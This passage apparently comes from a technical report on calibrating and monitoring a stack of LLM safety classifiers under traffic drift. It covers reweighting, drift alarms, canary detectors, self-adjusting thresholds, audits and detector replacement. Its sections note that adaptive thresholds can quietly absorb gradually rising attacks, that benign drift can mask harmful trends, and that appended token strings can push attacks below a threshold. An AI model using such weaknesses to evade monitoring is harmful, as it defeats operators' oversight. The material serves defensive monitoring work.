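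The density ratio is usually unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. An input's weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input is new, and any constant factor cancels out. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, each described by five variables, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After an artificial shift, ordinary intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with estimated ones.

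Reweighting is much harder for text, because a language model describes each input with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Leong tried it on four safety classifiers, using 300 calibration inputs. For three of the classifiers, the model fitted to estimate the ratio separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every calibration input received the minimum allowed weight of 0.1. With equal weights, the method had almost no effect. The effective sample size was still the full 300, which misleadingly looks like a perfect result.

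Compressing the inputs to 32 dimensions helped. The target was for the method's set of plausible labels to include the true label for 90% of inputs. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, this share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again. However, the calibration inputs were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so these figures don't show that reweighting controls the FPR on new benign traffic.

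An operator can check the estimated weights by testing the classifier on inputs it wasn't trained on. If it can't distinguish calibration traffic from new traffic, the weights are mostly noise. If it separates them perfectly, the new traffic may have no counterpart in the calibration set, in which case reweighting can't help. *KMM-CP* (2026) estimates the weights by kernel mean matching instead, but the underlying theorem still requires that every kind of new input could have occurred in the calibration traffic.

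A bound that holds with high confidence requires more calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for a small group and 0.99 for everything else. By the rule of thumb, the calibration set loses only about a sixth of its effective size, but bounds that scale with the largest ratio treat the set as 21 times smaller.

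If the operator can't estimate a ratio at all, weighting inputs by age is simpler. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proposes fixed weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. If traffic hasn't changed, the usual average bound still holds exactly, which isn't true of estimated density ratios. If traffic has changed, the FPR can exceed α by at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

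where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when the new input swaps places with calibration input i. The excess is small if old, dissimilar inputs carry little weight.

A 1% false-positive budget limits how fast the weights can shrink. With ρ = 0.99, they add up to less than 99, so the p-value never falls to 1% and the stack never raises an alarm. With ρ = 0.999 and a long history, the effective sample is about 2,000 inputs, with half the weight on the latest 700 or so. The weighting only works if the operator keeps collecting inputs known to be benign.

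### Alarms for drift

Reweighting and regrouping take effort, so operators need to know when traffic has changed enough to justify them. Leong ran 800 simulated tests of the KS monitors described earlier, using a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores. Each test used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on an unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after the change.

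Those tests were fairly easy because the new prompts were mostly harmful and replaced the old ones all at once. When new prompts were only part of the stream, they had to make up about 20% of it for the same monitor to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. In a simulation, a CUSUM detected a 4% share, but only after about 930 inputs.

Varied benign traffic raised the KS monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibration reduced it to 2.6%. Two runs of the same CUSUM experiment on mixed traffic gave contradictory results. Nearly every stream raised a false alarm in one run, but only 6.6% did in the other. Leong could not reconcile the two and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

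An operator should also track how often the whole stack raises an alarm, since this can reveal a change in how the detectors overlap. With a million independent requests a day and an FPR of 1%, the daily number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 100. A rise from 10,000 to 11,000 alarms would be obvious within a day, although the operator couldn't tell from the count alone whether benign traffic had changed or attacks had increased.

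Leong also tested "canary" classifiers, which warn of attacks on a particular detector. A canary scores the same inputs as the main classifier, and an alarm is raised when the two scores differ widely. The attack in this test appended a string of tokens chosen to lower the main classifier's score, and 49 attacked prompts scored below its threshold.

| Canaries | Attacks detected | Possible false-alarm rate on clean inputs |
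|---|---|---|
| Best one | 46 of 49 (93.9%) | 5% |
| Best two | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 5–10% |
| All three | 48 of 49 (98.0%) | 5–15% |

The last column follows from the thresholds, which let each canary flag 5% of clean inputs. Leong warns that the combined false-alarm rate was not held fixed as canaries were added, so the detection rates are upper limits on what a fixed rate would allow. The second canary's two extra detections could disappear after proper calibration. Canaries are also poor at detecting benign drift, because both classifiers may react to new benign traffic in the same way and so not disagree.

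### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Instead of waiting for a drift alarm, an operator can adjust the threshold after every request. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced an update of this kind for prediction sets. A version that acts directly on an alarm threshold q is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where eₜ is 1 if request t raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 1%, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.99η and each request without an alarm lowers it by 0.01η.

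This keeps the long-run alarm rate at α for any traffic whatsoever. Rearranging the rule gives eₜ − α = (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)/η. When we add this up over T requests, all the intermediate thresholds cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-\alpha)=\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta}.$$

If the threshold stays within a range of width D, the average alarm rate therefore differs from α by at most D/(ηT). With scores between 0 and 1 and η = 0.01, D is at most 1.01, so after a million requests the average alarm rate is within about 0.01 percentage points of a 1% target. This bound holds even if the data are not exchangeable or the detector is poor.

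The alarm rate can still be far from α for long stretches. A stack that flags everything for one day and nothing for the next 99 has a long-run rate of 1%. Larger steps adapt faster but make the threshold less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 with a 10% target error rate on stock-market volatility, and the error rate stayed near the target through the 2008 financial crisis. Their rule adjusts the nominal error level rather than the threshold. The same step would be far too large for a 1% target, because two alarms in a row would cut the level from 1% to 0.01%, and a third would switch alarms off for about the next 97 requests.

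Gibbs and Candès also have results on the error rate at individual steps. But *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, acknowledges that much of this theory assumes a fixed reference set of scores, even though the appropriate response to a shift is to recalibrate on recent data.

### The cost of adapting to everything

In the stock-market example, the true value becomes known after every prediction, so the rule can count errors. A safety stack has a record of its alarms but not of which ones were correct, so the rule controls the rate of all alarms, including correct ones. If harmful requests grow to 3% of traffic and the alarm rate stays at 1%, the stack can flag at most a third of them.

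The alarm count gives almost no warning of this. Suppose attacks increase over several months and the threshold climbs from 0.60 to 0.95. By the identity above, the number of alarms in excess of 1% over the whole period is (0.95 − 0.60)/0.01 = 35, no matter how many attacks arrived.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyzes this drawback. If all scores jump by δ and stay there, the rule produces about δ/η extra alarms in total before the alarm rate returns to α. If scores rise by a small amount c with each request, the long-run alarm rate is α + c/η, however high the scores eventually climb. In a simulation with α = 10%, a sudden jump of four standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26% before it fell back, while a gradual rise of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

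These scores are simulated, not taken from safety traffic, but a related limit applies to any monitor. Suppose a monitor must not exceed its permitted share of false alarms when benign scores drift by up to v per request in either direction. If benign scores fall by v per request while a harmful trend adds 2v, the data are the same as if benign scores had risen by v. The monitor is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm in the harmful case. Atarmla shows that benign drift can mask any harmful trend of up to 2v per request in this way, however large the accumulated shift becomes.

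An operator can keep the threshold from adapting to attacks by updating it only on randomly chosen requests that reviewers have judged benign. The identity then applies to the FPR, but the threshold adapts slowly. With 200 reviewed benign requests a day and η = 0.01, it takes about 50 days to guarantee an FPR within one percentage point of the target. A simpler precaution is to limit how far the threshold can move before someone has to approve the change. A threshold that keeps moving in one direction is a sign of a problem, even if the alarm rate is on target.

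### Auditing live traffic

Live requests are not labeled as benign or harmful, so the operator has to review a sample to estimate the FPR. To check whether the FPR is still 1% or has doubled to 2%, the operator can draw requests at random, review them, discard the harmful ones and count how many of the rest raised an alarm. Keeping the chance of a wrong answer below 5% in both cases takes about 1,570 benign requests, and the operator concludes that the rate has doubled if 23 or more raised an alarm. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 52 hours. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes ten times as many requests.

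Reviewing alarms is far quicker, because the logs already show how many there were. When nearly all traffic is benign,

$$\text{FPR}\approx\text{alarm rate}\times\text{share of alarms that are false}.$$

The service with a million benign requests a day normally has 10,800 alarms, of which 800 are genuine. Suppose that one day it has 20,800. If the FPR has doubled, 96% of those alarms are false, but if attacks caused the rise, 48% are. To tell which happened, the operator can review nine randomly chosen alarms and conclude that the FPR has doubled if at least eight are false, and that attacks caused the rise otherwise. Whichever explanation is true, the chance of choosing the wrong one is less than 5%. This assumes that reviewers judge correctly, and borderline requests would require a larger sample.

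Reviewed alarms can't always replace a random sample. They all score above the current threshold, so adding them to the calibration set would raise the threshold. They also can't be used to estimate how many attacks the stack misses. Missed attacks are hard to find by random sampling too. If the stack misses 200 a day among a million unflagged requests, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 of those requests to find one, on average.

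The operator can combine reviews of alarms with reviews of other requests by weighting each reviewed input by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers see 10% of alarms and 0.1% of other requests, each reviewed alarm counts as 10 inputs and each of the others as 1,000. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses the same idea for the reverse problem, where the error to limit is accepting an unfamiliar image as normal. Experts label every image the system rejects and a random share p of those it accepts, and each unfamiliar image they find in that share counts as 1/p images.

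The system then sets the most permissive threshold that keeps an upper limit on the error rate within the budget. This limit holds at all times and for all thresholds simultaneously, so the system can keep updating the threshold without lowering the confidence level. This matters for routine audits too, because an operator who runs a separate 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false result in a year.

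The time needed to find a usable threshold grows roughly with 1/α², so a 1% limit takes about 25 times as long as a 5% limit. The guarantee also assumes independent inputs from an unchanging source. *ASAT* (2025), which updates the scoring function as well as the threshold, has the same weakness when traffic changes. It suggests restarting the procedure whenever a monitor detects a change, so that the guarantee applies separately to each stable period.

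### When a detector changes

Operators can predict one kind of shift exactly, because they cause it by updating a detector or the model it protects. How much they must recalibrate depends on the combining rule. Under the any-alarm rule with a Bonferroni split, only the updated detector needs a new threshold, because the other detectors' FPRs haven't changed. A jointly calibrated or learned combiner needs recalibrating as a whole. If the protected model changes, every detector that reads its activations counts as updated.

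A safe replacement has seven steps:

1. Keep the old stack running, and store the full text of recent benign inputs. Old scores are useless for the new detector.
2. Run the new detector on those inputs. For a probe, run the updated model on them as well.
3. Recompute the scales that make the detectors' scores comparable, and refit the combiner if it is a learned one. Then freeze both.
4. Set the threshold on benign inputs that played no part in the previous step.
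5. Compare the old and new stacks' recall on the same attacks, at the same FPR and separately for each family of attacks.
6. Run the new stack in shadow mode on live traffic, where it logs alarms without acting on them. Review a random sample of all its alarms to estimate the FPR, and some that only one of the two stacks raised to see what has changed.
7. Switch over, and restart the drift monitors with scores from the new stack. Keep the old version available in case the alarm count jumps.

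Each recalibration risks drawing an unlucky calibration set. With δ = 5% and twelve independent recalibrations a year, the chance that at least one threshold is too loose is 46%. Using δ = 0.4% for each recalibration keeps the yearly risk below 5%, but raises the smallest workable calibration set for a 1% budget from 299 inputs to 550.

A vendor may also update a detector without announcing it. The operator can catch this by sending the same few hundred prompts to every detector each day and comparing the scores with earlier ones, allowing for detectors whose scores vary between runs. If a detector's scores change, the operator can switch it off while recalibrating under the any-alarm rule. This lowers recall but can't raise the FPR, because the remaining detectors flag only inputs that the full stack would have flagged. Under the all-alarm rule, switching a detector off can raise the FPR,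 so the operator has to tighten the remaining thresholds first.
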